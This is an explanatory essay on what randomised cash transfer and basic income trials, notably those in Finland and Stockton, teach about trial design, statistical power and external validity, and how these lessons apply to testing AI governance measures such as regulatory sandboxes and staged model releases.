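# What cash transfer experiments teach about testing AI governance interventions before scaling them

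## What a policy pilot is

A policy pilot is a small or temporary version of a policy, which a government or charity runs to learn something before deciding on the full version. Pilots are common in schooling, policing, health care and welfare. Some are randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the policy. Many are not, and some are never evaluated. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) recounts that a British government review in 2003 defined a pilot as a rigorous early evaluation and then found that, on this definition, "many pilots aren't pilots!"

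Cash payments are among the policies that researchers have piloted longest and documented best. Since 1968, governments and charities have given money to thousands of people, with few conditions or none, and compared their lives with those of people who got nothing extra. AI governance is much younger. It consists of the laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and regulators and developers already run schemes that look like pilots. Whether researchers can learn from those schemes what they learn from cash trials depends on how a trial produces knowledge.

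### How a randomised trial works

A town council might want to know whether an unconditional €300 a month would help its 2,000 unemployed residents find work. It could pay all of them and count how many had jobs a year later. If 33% were working, the council would still learn very little about whether the money helped, because some of those people would have found jobs anyway. It would need to know how many would have been working without the payments, which nobody can observe.

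The council therefore needs another group to compare the recipients with. Last year's unemployed are a poor choice, since the economy may have improved. People who did not apply for the money are no better, since those who apply may be keener to work. Economists call this second difficulty the selection problem.

A lottery avoids both problems. The council draws 1,000 names to receive the money, the treatment group, and leaves the other 1,000 on their usual benefits as the control group. *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a guide for British officials by Haynes, Service and colleagues, explains trials using an invented back-to-work scheme of the same size. Because chance alone decides who is in each group, the groups should be alike on average in age, health and motivation, and in whatever nobody thought to measure. If 330 people in the treatment group are working after a year, and 300 in the control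 group, the estimated effect of the money is 3 percentage points, whereas the council that paid everyone might have claimed an effect of 33 points.

Mistaking an ineffective programme for a successful one is expensive. In 2003 the British Department for Work and Pensions ran a trial of extra help for people on Incapacity Benefit, costing £1,400 on average. According to Haynes and colleagues, the trial found no benefit over the standard support. Many programmes like it would have looked successful on a simple count of people back in work.

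The 3-point gap could still be due to chance. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out, by convention at the 95% level. For the invented town, it runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 7. The interval includes zero, but this does not mean that the payments have no effect. Hawkins and Samuels (2021), in *Use of Confidence Intervals in Interpreting Nonstatistically Significant Results*, advise researchers to decide beforehand what size of effect would matter and then see where the interval lies. If the council would fund the scheme only for a gain of 5 points or more, its question is still open, because the interval contains both 0 and 5. With 20,000 people and the same employment rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.7 and 4.3 points. This would exclude both 0 and 5, showing that the payments work but not well enough for the council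 to fund them.

If the council could repeat its trial many times, about 95 in every 100 of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. Hawkins and Samuels warn against the common reading that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it. To put a probability on a particular interval, a statistician needs a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated belief about the effect before the data come in.

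A lottery also has limits that confidence intervals don't measure. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) point out that it doesn't prevent differences between the groups from arising after the draw. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide who is in which group, but in a cash trial everyone knows, and people in the control group may behave or answer surveys differently just because they are disappointed.

### A sound result and one that holds elsewhere

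If the council does everything well, it learns something about these 2,000 people in this town in this year. Researchers call a trial internally valid when its design and conduct keep bias out. External validity is how far a result found in one place, time and group holds in another.

Deaton and Cartwright argue that researchers check carefully whether a result is right for the people studied, but often assume that it will hold elsewhere. A cause usually works only when other conditions are present, which they call support factors. For example, a €300 payment might help people find work by covering bus fares to interviews, in which case it will do nothing in a town with no vacancies. They cite 29 estimates of how much school attendance rises with conditional cash transfers, which are payments that depend on children attending school or clinics. All but four show a gain, but the estimates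 range from minus 8 to plus 38 percentage points. A minister who read only one of those studies could be badly wrong about the size of the effect at home, and possibly about its direction.

Repeating the trial does not fully solve this. Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food from the farmer each morning, until he wrings its neck on Christmas morning. A randomised trial would have led the chicken to expect the same thing, because it did not know why the farmer fed it.

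Defenders of trials accept much of this. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, a primer from a research network whose members have run more than 1,100 such studies, says that every method of evaluation has the same problem, and that a good trial at least gets the answer right where it took place. It recommends combining trial results with theory and local knowledge. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to assume by default that a result will apply elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright want a positive reason to think it will, and they accuse some of J-PAL's own summaries of assuming it will until someone objects. Their demand seems safer when the new setting differs a lot from the old one.

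### Measuring, rehearsing and persuading

The council often wants other things from a pilot besides the answer. In *How do you design a universal basic income experiment?*, Chrisp and Smyth reviewed 38 experiments in richer countries and sorted their goals into research (measuring an effect), piloting (rehearsing delivery) and politics (winning support).

These aims call for different designs. To measure an effect, researchers need real doubt about the outcome, a control group, and a scheme that stays the same throughout. Officials rehearsing delivery want to fix faults as they find them, and need a version their government could legally run and afford. A campaigner wants a visible success, preferably at the most capable sites. Chrisp and Smyth note that many basic income experiments tested schemes that the sponsoring government had no power to introduce, and infer that a large part of the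 purpose was to persuade somebody else.

Ettelt and colleagues describe pilots whose aims conflicted. In 2006 thirteen English local authorities began giving some users of social care a budget to buy their own services, while others, chosen by lottery, had to wait. Less than a year into the programme, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that the budgets would become national policy. Local staff then had to prepare for the national scheme while explaining to the control group why they could not have a budget yet. In another case, the health department ran a trial of remote health monitoring with over 6,000 participants while paying for a network that encouraged local health services to invest in the technology. The study covers only three programmes from one department, so it cannot show how common such conflicts are. But the three were among the more rigorous British pilots, so ordinary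 pilots are unlikely to do better.

A political motive need not spoil the measurement. According to J-PAL, Mexico's president Ernesto Zedillo expected that a successor might scrap his cash programme PROGRESA, so he ordered an outside evaluation. A lottery assigned 320 of 506 communities to receive the programme first. Zedillo hoped to win support with evidence that an opponent would find hard to dismiss, and the programme survived the change of government in 2000. Ettelt (2014), in *Let’s be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, asks governments to say openly whether a pilot is meant to promote a policy or to question it, and doubts that a randomised trial suits a pilot meant to promote one. A government may also run a pilot to delay a decision. De Wispelaere, Doussard and Chrisp (2025), in *Basic income trials and the politics of scale*, observe that a time-limited trial relieves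 the pressure for a permanent policy.

### From the negative income tax to basic income

The first large social experiments to assign participants by lottery tested a negative income tax, which guarantees a sum to households with no earnings and withdraws part of it for each dollar a household earns. With a guarantee of $1,000 a month and a withdrawal rate of 50%, a household earning $600 would receive $700, and payments would stop at earnings of $2,000. In *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*, Widerquist (2024) counts five experiments between 1968 and 1980: New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Seattle and Denver; Gary, Indiana; and Manitoba, Canada. The largest, in Seattle and Denver, had a treatment group of about 4,800. In Gary, the sample fell from 1,799 families to 967 as people dropped out. IRP, a poverty research institute that helped design the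 first two experiments, credits the experiments with a lasting influence on research methods in the social sciences.

Most of the attention went to how much people worked. Across the four American experiments, husbands in the treatment groups worked on average between 5% and 7.9% fewer hours than those in the control groups. Widerquist explains that few if any quit their jobs, and that hours fell mainly because people who lost a job took longer to find the next one. Many commentators nonetheless took the figures to mean that the same share of breadwinners had quit. The results also couldn't be applied directly to the whole country, because most of the families had incomes near the poverty line, where a guaranteed income is large compared with wages. In one computer simulation, the national reduction was 1.6%, compared with 4.5% in Gary, though a simulated figure depends a good deal on the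 modeler's assumptions.

Political interest faded in the late 1970s. The current wave of trials tests basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no means test and no duty to work. According to De Wispelaere and colleagues, the wave began with a project in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh in 2011 and has spread to more than two dozen countries, with over 150 trials in the United States alone. Three of these trials, which differ greatly in size and sponsor, are useful cases.

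In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid a basic income to 2,000 unemployed people chosen by lottery from across the country. Researchers compared them with a large control group.

In Stockton, a city of about 300,000 people in California, a project led by the mayor used donated money to give 125 residents $500 a month for two years from February 2019. The project chose them by lottery from neighbourhoods at or below the city's median income.

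In Kenya, the American charity GiveDirectly pays whole villages, and a lottery determines which villages receive money and for how long. *Universal basic income pilots*, an early account from Brookings, describes payments to about 6,000 people for over a decade.

### Trying out rules for AI

Two practices in AI governance resemble these trials. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some legal relief. For example, a bank might use an AI system to judge a few thousand customers' loan applications while the regulator watches and agrees not to enforce a particular rule. In a staged release, a developer gives larger and larger groups access to an AI model, and decides between stages whether to continue, change or stop. Staged release matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable when they appear.

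People who write AI rules have reason to test them first, because they must regulate products whose effects they cannot predict well. A rule that is too loose lets harm through, while one that is too strict keeps useful products from people and may favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. A law is also slow to undo once firms have organised themselves around it. For example, requiring developers to let outsiders examine each new model before release might catch dangerous faults or might mostly add a month's delay, and argument alone is unlikely to settle which.

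When one authority sets a policy for a whole country, there is again no comparison group, because the sample size, as J-PAL notes, is one. A regulator can seldom assign a law by lottery, so it usually has to vary something smaller, such as which firms or users a procedure covers first.

### Five questions for any trial

Cash trials tend to have the same weaknesses, and asking five questions reveals most of them. These questions also apply to a sandbox or a model release.

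1. Is the thing tested the policy in question? Experimenters can hand out a basic income, but they cannot raise the taxes that would pay for one. Widerquist points out that they must either ignore the taxes or imitate them, somewhat clumsily, with a negative income tax.

2. Could the trial detect the effect? Every trial has a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a trial of its size would probably find. In the invented town, if "probably" means four times in five, it is about 6 percentage points. A true gain of 3 points would escape notice about seven times in ten. Researchers should do this sum before they start; once the data are in, Hawkins and Samuels consider it irrelevant and look to the confidence interval.

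3. Who else is affected? A spillover is an effect on people who did not receive the policy. If the paid residents took jobs that the control group would otherwise have had, the council would see a gap between the groups although no extra person in town was working. Researchers can often deal with this by assigning whole communities to treatment or control, at the price of a larger and costlier trial.

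4. Would the effect survive scaling? Payments to 2,000 people scattered across a country will not move its wages. Payments to everyone might. If many people worked a little less, employers might offer more to attract them, and some would return to work. Economists call such an economy-wide change a general equilibrium effect, and a small trial leaves it out.

5. Who bears the risk? Someone who receives cash for two years risks fairly little, mainly the loss of the money when it stops. J-PAL rules out trials of anything highly likely to cause harm, and tells researchers to weigh the risks to people outside the study too. With cash those are usually modest. With a powerful AI model, or a safety rule that a regulator has suspended, the people harmed may never have enrolled in anything, and nobody will have asked for their consent.

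## What Finland tested

On 29 May 2015, Juha Sipilä's new coalition government in Finland published its programme, which included a one-line promise to run a basic income experiment. By the time the first payments went out on 9 January 2017, the planners had given up most of what they had wanted to test.

### From the plan to the law

The government asked a research group led by Kela, the agency that pays Finland's basic benefits, to design the trial. The group began in October 2015 and had to have it running by 1 January 2017. Kangas, who led the planning, calls this timetable "completely unrealistic" in *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment*.

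The researchers first ruled out a full basic income, because paying everyone €1,000 a month would have tripled the cost of income transfers. They could not run a negative income tax either, because Finland had no register of monthly incomes until 2019. That left a partial basic income, about as large as the lowest existing benefits, with earnings-related benefits paid on top. In March 2016 they recommended testing three levels of payment between €550 and €700 a month, each with its own tax rate. They wanted a nationwide lottery, with separate samples of low earners and the self-employed, and local trials in which a large share of residents would receive the money, to detect effects on the wider community.

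Employed people were cut from the plan because of taxes. In a national scheme, a person with a steady job would receive the basic income and pay much of it back in higher tax, so a realistic test needs a new tax schedule for participants. The Finnish Tax Administration was about to change its register system and said it could not make the adjustments in time. The Ministry of Finance refused to provide extra money for the work. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen 2021) reports that, for political reasons, the government did not want to delay the trial. In May 2016 the minister of social affairs suggested starting with unemployed people on flat-rate benefits, whose bank details Kela already had.

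The budget of €20 million had the same effect. In Kela's *The Finnish basic income experiment* (2016), Kangas put the cost of including one freelancer at about €14,000, so the whole budget would have covered some 1,400 freelancers even with no administrative costs. Unemployed people cost much less because, as long as they stayed out of work, Kela could pay them from the money it would have spent on their benefits anyway. The trial's own budget paid only when they found a job. The planners hoped to do the same with other benefits and reach 10,000 people, but administrative obstacles stopped them. Kangas recalled in *The research project against all odds*, an interview with the Nordic Labour Journal, that they had once imagined 100,000. Kela's programmers were also busy with another reform, and the payment system they had time to adapt could handle 2,000 people, or perhaps 3,000.

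The constitution set further limits. The researchers did not want to rely on volunteers, and a compulsory trial needed its own law. Parliament's constitutional law committee examined the bill in November 2016. The committee accepted that the state may treat people in the same situation differently for a limited time in order to learn something (Perustuslakivaliokunta, *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 51/2016 vp*, 2016). But it wanted the rules of the lottery written into the law rather than left to computer code, and it asked for a clear provision that the trial would not reduce anyone's benefits. The planners had already chosen a single payment level for constitutional reasons, and that level had to match the existing benefit because they could not force anyone to accept less than before.

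The government submitted its bill on 20 October 2016. The Social Democrats wanted to wait for the new income register. A member of the Left Alliance, a party that supports basic income, said the trial was a partial basic income "in the same sense as a fork is a partial meal". But Parliament passed the law in December with five votes against. Kela drew the names on 15 December and posted letters to the people selected on 28 December.

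### What the 2,000 received

The lottery covered 175,222 people aged 25 to 58 who had received minimum unemployment benefit from Kela in November 2016. It assigned 2,000 of them to the treatment group and the other 173,222 to the control group. Most had been out of work for a long time. They had worked an average of 24 days in 2016, and about a third had no more than basic education.

Each person in the treatment group received €560 a month, tax-free, for two years. They kept it however much they earned and did not have to look for work. For someone who stayed unemployed, it was worth about the same after tax as the benefit it replaced, whereas the American experiments of the 1970s had added money to what families already had.

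People who received the basic income kept more of their pay when they took a job. People in the control group could earn €300 a month before their unemployment benefit fell by 50 cents for each additional euro. They also paid tax on their wages, and many lost housing benefit. The participation tax rate is the share of a new wage that a person loses to tax and withdrawn benefits when moving from unemployment into work. For a job paying €2,000 a month, roughly what a full-time cleaner earns, Verho and colleagues report an average rate of 65.5% in the control group and 42.5% in the treatment group. At those rates, a person in the control group would keep €690 of the €2,000, and a person in the treatment group €1,150. For a part-time job paying €1,000 a month, the advantage was much smaller, about €118. The gain was largest for full-time jobs, which many of these people may have had little chance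 of getting.

Verho and colleagues describe the experiment as "a bundle of treatments that varied across subgroups". Unemployment benefit is higher for people with children, and for 42% of the treatment group the old benefit had been worth more than €560. These people could claim the difference, which kept the promise that nobody would lose out, but only if they registered as jobseekers and followed the usual rules. For them, the trial improved the reward for working but left most of the conditions in place.

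### The missing taxes

Participants paid the existing income tax on their wages and no tax on the basic income. The state can afford this for 2,000 people, but Kangas reports that a tax-free payment of €550 to the whole population, with no other change in taxes, would leave a deficit of about €11 billion, or a fifth of the state budget. The planners calculated that Finland would need a flat tax of 43% on all other income to cover the cost.

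Such a tax would undo much of the incentive. For a single person taking a job at €2,000 a month, the trial lowered the participation tax rate by about 28 percentage points. In the planners' simulation of the scheme with the 43% tax, the rate falls by only 5.5 points. At €1,000 a month, the trial lowered the rate by about 18 points, while the funded scheme raises it by 12, from 51.7% to 63.6%. A single parent with two children would also lose more of a €2,000 wage under the funded scheme than under the existing system. These are simulations of one simple tax, and a government could raise part of the money in other ways, such as taxing capital more heavily. However the scheme is funded, the trial included none of the people who would pay the most.

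Before the trial began, Kangas defended testing the tax-free version, though he wrote that "no one is proposing" to adopt it. He asked, "If this generous model has no effect, what will?" With so small a sample, the researchers could detect only a large effect, so they needed a strong incentive.

This argument is reasonable, but it only helps if the experiment finds little or no effect. If people do not respond to an extra €460 a month, they probably will not respond to an extra €100 either. If employment had risen a lot, the government would still have known little about how a scheme with a 43% tax would work. Neither result could show whether people already in work would cut their hours.

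### Two years of results

Finland's official registers record everyone's employment, so the researchers could track nearly everyone in both groups without surveying them. In 2017 people in the control group worked 49 days on average. The treatment group worked 1.5 days more, with a confidence interval from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. Average earnings in the two groups were nearly identical.

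Verho and colleagues consider this precise enough to rule out any economically important effect, given how much the incentive had improved. They compare it with Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project of the 1990s, which offered a temporary wage supplement to people on welfare who took full-time work. If the Finns had responded as strongly as the Canadians, their employment would have risen by about 25%, or 12 days, far outside the interval. A smaller gain remains possible. The interval runs from a 5% fall to an 11% rise, so this evidence does not rule out an 8% rise, which a minister might welcome.

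Two opposite effects might also have cancelled each other out. The higher reward for working could have drawn some people into jobs, while the freedom from job-search duties let others stop looking for work. Verho and colleagues doubt this, because the treatment group made little use of that freedom. In 2017 its members spent an average of almost 100 days in training and other employment programmes, only 11% fewer than the control group, and two-thirds still agreed an employment plan with a caseworker. They probably kept attending the programmes because participants receive extra allowances. Still, the experiment tested only one version of the basic income, so the researchers could not directly separate the two effects. They would have needed another group with the same reward for working but the old duties.

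In 2018 the gap widened to 6.6 days, against a control average of 77 days. The interval, from 1.3 to 11.9 days, excludes zero. Taken alone, this result looks like a modest success after a year's delay.

However, on 1 January 2018 the same government introduced the activation model. Unemployed people now had to show, every three months, that they had worked at least 18 hours, earned a small sum from a business or spent five days in employment services. Otherwise they lost 4.65% of their benefit for the next three months, about €32 a month for someone on the minimum rate. The reform applied in full to people in the control group who were still claiming benefits, 63% of the group at the end of 2017. In the treatment group, it could reduce only the top-ups that some people claimed, not the €560.

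The lottery still guaranteed that the two groups had been alike at the start, but the experiment compared a basic income with the ordinary benefit in 2017 and with a benefit that carried new penalties in 2018. The new penalties were a confounder, an outside influence that affects the two groups differently and so gets mixed up with the effect under study.

The reform could have pushed the result in either direction. *Evaluation of the experiment*, by Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues, explains that the threat of a cut might have driven people in the control group into jobs, in which case the figure of 6.6 days understates the effect of the basic income. Or the threat might have driven them into training courses that left less time to look for work, in which case the figure overstates it. The evaluation cites a separate study which found that the activation model had little effect on the employment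 of people on these benefits. If that is right, a good part of the 6.6 days may be a slow response to the basic income, but the trial cannot show how much.

The figure that most people heard had the same problem. The final results appeared in May 2020, five years after the announcement. *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, reported a gain of six days for November 2017 to October 2018. The researchers had fixed this period in advance, which is good practice because it stops anyone from choosing the most flattering months afterwards. But ten of the twelve months came after the reform, and fixing the period did not protect the result from that change in the law.

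The government could have kept a clean comparison by postponing the activation model by a year or by exempting a random part of the control group from it. *The Rise (and Fall) of the Basic Income Experiment in Finland* (De Wispelaere, Halmetoja and Pulkka, 2018) suggests that nobody in the government saw a conflict because ministers regarded both policies as ways of getting unemployed people into work, although one removed conditions and the other added them.

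### Did the money make people happier?

The registers could not show how people felt, so the researchers ran a telephone survey between October and December 2018. They tried to reach all 2,000 people in the treatment group and 5,000 from the control group. They interviewed 586 and 1,047 people respectively, and reported response rates of 31% and 20%.

People who received the basic income were more satisfied with their lives and reported less mental strain, depression and loneliness. They also had more trust in other people and in public institutions. Many reports on the trial present these findings as its second main result, alongside the employment figures.

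The telephone survey is much weaker evidence. The lottery made the two full groups alike, but those who answered the survey could still differ. If contented people were more willing to take part when they had benefited from the experiment, the survey would show a difference in wellbeing even if the money had changed nothing. People with a foreign mother tongue made up about 25% of the trial, but only 13% of those interviewed in the treatment group and 10% in the control group. Jauhiainen and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, which corrects for recorded characteristics such as age and language, but not for mood.

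Comparing the survey with the registers gives an idea of how large the distortion could be. In Ylikännö and Kangas, *Basic income and employment*, 35% of respondents in the treatment group and 28% in the control group said they had a job. The registers, which cover everyone, show 27% and 25%. The two sources may define employment a little differently, but the survey seems to have reached a disproportionate share of people with jobs, especially in the treatment group. Since people with jobs tend to be more content, some of the difference in wellbeing may come from who answered.

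The researchers also had no earlier survey to compare the answers with, because they had left participants alone during the trial so that they would not feel observed. The treatment group knew they were part of a famous experiment and may have wanted it to look good. The control group had just spent most of a year under the activation model, which may have made them feel worse. Minna Ylikännö, who headed the research team at Kela, said when the results came out that the study could not establish with certainty that the basic income had caused the differences between the groups.

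Later evidence makes the finding more believable. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* uses health registers, which do not depend on anyone agreeing to an interview. It finds that people on the basic income used fewer psychiatric drugs and made fewer primary care visits for mental health during the two years. The difference largely faded once the payments stopped. The basic income therefore seems likely to have improved mental health, though the survey is a poor guide to how much.

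### A good trial of a different policy

Jauhiainen and colleagues argue that Finland showed a country can plan, carry out and evaluate a nationwide randomised trial of a social benefit. Participation was compulsory, so the trial avoided the selection problem that comes with volunteers, and fewer than a hundred people left the treatment group in two years. A local factory closure could not spoil the comparison because the sample was national. Kangas quotes with approval Widerquist's judgement that the study was well designed to show how a small basic income would affect people on unemployment benefits.

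De Wispelaere and colleagues are more critical, and one of them, Pulkka, had helped to write the planners' first report. They object that the government tested a model it could not introduce without the €11 billion deficit, on a timetable set by the 2019 election. They also say that taxing the two groups differently damaged the trial's internal validity. This last objection seems too strong, because the tax exemption was part of the treatment and the comparison between the groups was still fair. But the trial tested a different policy from a basic income for the whole country.

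A trial in 2019 could have used the new income register and perhaps a proper tax model. But only one of the three coalition parties favoured basic income, and a postponed trial might never have taken place. The government presented its bill as the first phase of a larger experiment, so a limited start was defensible at the time. The larger experiment did not follow, and people treated the limited one as a test of basic income in general, with one headline calling its first results the "last nail in the coffin of basic income".

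Before a trial begins, its sponsors should write down the policy they are considering and list every way the tested version differs from it. This simple safeguard takes almost no effort. The Finnish government never wrote down such a policy. The closest thing is the planners' costed scheme of €550 a month, and a list based on it might have looked like this:

| | National scheme | Version tested | Consequence for the result |
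|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Adults in general, including those in work | People aged 25–58 on minimum unemployment benefit | Misses workers who might cut their hours |
| Taxes | 43% on all other income | Existing taxes | Exaggerates the reward for taking a job |
| Conditions | None | None for the €560, but job-search rules for top-ups | Weakens the test of removing conditions |
| Duration | Permanent | Two years, known in advance | Could push either way |
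| Coverage | Everyone in each town | About one in 88 of those eligible | Misses effects on wages and neighbours |

The sponsors can then check whether the difference in each row could change their decision. If it could, they can redesign the trial, postpone it or claim less for it. The planners had the figures for the tax row in March 2016, nine months before the first payment. Those figures were enough to show that even a large rise in employment would not have justified the national scheme.

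## What Stockton could detect

Researchers in Finland could follow almost everyone in their trial through official registers. Those in Stockton had far fewer participants and depended on surveys. Michael Tubbs, then the city's mayor, led the project. Donations funded the payments of $500 a month until January 2021, and the budget determined the size of the treatment group.

West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, describe how they recruited participants. They posted invitations to 4,200 households, and 478 people applied. A lottery put 131 of them in the treatment group and 200 in the control group. (The usual figure of 125 recipients seems to leave out a few whom the project added in case others fell seriously ill.)

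### How small an effect a trial can find

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When a lottery assigns individuals to two groups, the minimum detectable effect at that power is approximately:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ on the outcome. Multiplying SD by the square root gives the standard error, the typical difference between the groups that would arise by chance alone.

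The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall below that threshold half the time. The true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger for the estimate to exceed the threshold in four trials out of five.

For Stockton, the square root is 0.112, so the minimum detectable effect is about 0.31 standard deviations, compared with about 0.06 for Finland. West and Castro give a planned minimum detectable effect of "f = 0.30". Statisticians normally define f as half the effect in standard deviations, so this would mean 0.6 standard deviations, but 0.3 fits their sample much better.

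For a yes-or-no outcome, standard deviations convert easily into percentage points. If a share p of people have a job, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.47 when p is one third. An effect of 0.31 standard deviations is then about 15 percentage points (0.31 × 0.47). Employment in Stockton would have had to rise from 33% to 48%, or fall to 18%, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the change.

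Greater precision is expensive because halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people. To detect a change of 5 points, Stockton would have needed about 1,400 people in each group. The payments alone would have cost nearly $17 million instead of $1.6 million.

### The first year

*Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, March 2021) reported that the share of recipients in full-time work had risen from 28% to 40% in a year. In the control group it had risen from 32% to 37%. The summary said that the cash "enabled recipients to find full-time employment", a claim that made headlines.

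Recipients had gained 12 points and the control group 5. That 7-point difference is less than half the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. If the true effect were 7 points and everyone answered the survey, a trial of this size would produce a significant result about one time in four. The confidence interval around a 7-point estimate would run from about −3 to about 17 points. Recipients had also started from a lower level, so after a year the two groups were only 3 points apart.

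The first-year report contained no significance test for employment. West and Castro ran one for the final paper, using a broader measure that counted people caring for family at home as employed, and found no significant difference. They had usable answers from 46 recipients and 65 people in the control group. Their published statistics imply a gain of about 9 percentage points, with an interval from roughly minus 4 to plus 22.

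Other first-year findings are stronger. The share of recipients who could cover an unexpected $400 bill without borrowing rose from 25% to 52%, compared with a rise from 25% to 28% in the control group. Even a small trial can detect an effect that large.

Recipients also reported better mental health. On a questionnaire that scores psychological distress from 10 to 50, their average fell from 21.3 to 18.4, while the control group's rose from 20.8 to 21.4. Scores below 20 suggest a person is well. Recipients also did significantly better on five of the eight scales in a general health questionnaire.

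The evidence for steadier incomes is weaker than it looks. West and Castro report that monthly income varied by 19% among recipients and 26% in the control group. They used a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also counted $500 for any month a recipient reported no income. This is reasonable, since the recipient did get $500, but adding a fixed sum to an irregular income automatically makes the total steadier.

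Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. By February 2020, only about 175 people were answering the distress questions. In a group that size, a simple comparison is significant only if the gap is at least 0.3 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.15, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least double the true effect. The mental health gains were probably real, but they may well have been smaller than the published figures.

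### Why the second year looked different

The pandemic reached California just as the second year began. West and Castro analysed the two years separately, so the pandemic did not affect the first year's results. In the second year they found no significant difference in income volatility, psychological distress, employment or the ability to pay a $400 bill. Of the eight health scales, only physical functioning still differed significantly. Six months after the payments stopped, they found no significant differences.

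One explanation is that the money really had less effect in the second year. Castro told the news site CalMatters that the second year showed limits, and that $500 a month "is not a panacea for all social ills". A family that has lost its childcare and half its wages may need much more than $500 a month to feel secure.

Attrition, the loss of participants who leave a study or stop answering, also limited what Stockton could detect. Recipients did not have to answer surveys to keep their money, and by the last survey about 55% of the treatment group and 35% of the control group remained, or about 70 people in each. The formula then gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.47 standard deviations, or 22 percentage points in the employment rate.

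Most of the attrition had already happened by February 2020, so it explains less of the change between the two years than it might seem to. The number of people answering the distress questions fell from 175 that month to 155 a year later, which raises the minimum detectable effect only from 0.42 to 0.45.

Losing participants can also bias a result. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, points out that people who receive cash may keep answering surveys through hard times, while struggling people in the control group drop out. The remaining control group then looks better off than the full group would, which makes the cash look less useful. West and Castro say that attrition was unrelated to group assignment, but this is hard to reconcile with rates of 55% and 35%. They acknowledge that people may have dropped out for reasons related to the outcomes, which nobody can check.

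Pandemic relief is a third explanation. Congress sent most adults $1,200 in spring 2020 and another $600 that winter. From March to July 2020 it also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, so an unemployed person in the control group could receive about five times as much extra money as the trial paid. Answers to the $400 question fit this explanation. Among recipients, the share who could pay stayed at about half from February 2020 onwards. In the control group it rose from about 30% to 40% a year later, and to about 50% by August 2021, which closed the gap, although attrition may have contributed.

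West and Castro assessed the second year by comparing people who had similar scores in February 2020, after a year of payments. This tests whether the groups moved further apart during the second year, so it would not detect a first-year reduction in distress that simply lasted. Their adjusted averages suggest that the reduction did largely last. The gap in distress was 3.0 points in February 2020 and 2.8 points in February 2021, and it disappeared only after the payments ended. For mental health, then, "no significant effect in the second year" may partly mean "no further improvement".

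### A larger trial

The OpenResearch trial, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, had few of these problems. It ran from November 2020 to October 2023 in parts of Texas and Illinois and enrolled 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen by lottery, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

The $50 gave people in the control group a reason to stay in touch. They did not know they were the control group, according to the University of Chicago Inclusive Economy Lab (2025), which supported the study, so they had less reason to be disappointed. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports response rates of 97% midway through the trial and 96% at the end. The researchers also had employers' wage records and time diaries from a phone app.

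The study found that the money reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points. Participants worked one to two fewer hours a week, and so did their partners. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Most of the freed time went to leisure.

For groups of this size, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points of employment. An estimate of 4.1 points can still be statistically significant, because it only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.6 points.

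Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality, although many supporters of guaranteed income had hoped that people with a financial cushion would hold out for better jobs. The trial's confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 0.022 standard deviations, which makes the finding of no effect informative. The Stockton experiment could not have ruled out a gain ten times as large.

Participants in the OpenResearch trial reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference was gone in the second and third. Almost everyone was still answering, so attrition cannot explain the change. Some of the fading in Stockton's second year may therefore have been real, although the OpenResearch trial took place during the pandemic and its aftermath too.

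### What 122 pilots add up to

Tubbs later founded an organisation that helped other cities start pilots, and many followed. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 35 were randomised trials with published outcomes, and 30 of those reported effects on employment.

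Half of the 30 had a treatment group of 151 people or fewer. Among the 26 with known attrition, the average loss was 37%. The typical pilot was therefore about as imprecise as Stockton:

| Trial | Treatment group | Control group | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | In percentage points, if one third are employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2,000 | 173,222 | 0.06 | 3 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.11 | 5 |
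| Median US pilot, before attrition | 151 | 175 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Stockton, at the start | 131 | 200 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Stockton, at the last survey | about 72 | about 70 | 0.47 | 22 |

The 30 pilots' estimated effects on employment range from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20, with an average rise of 0.8. Much of this spread is probably noise. For a pilot of median size with typical attrition, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points in the estimates, and the observed standard deviation across the pilots is 8.4. The average is not very informative, because it gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202.

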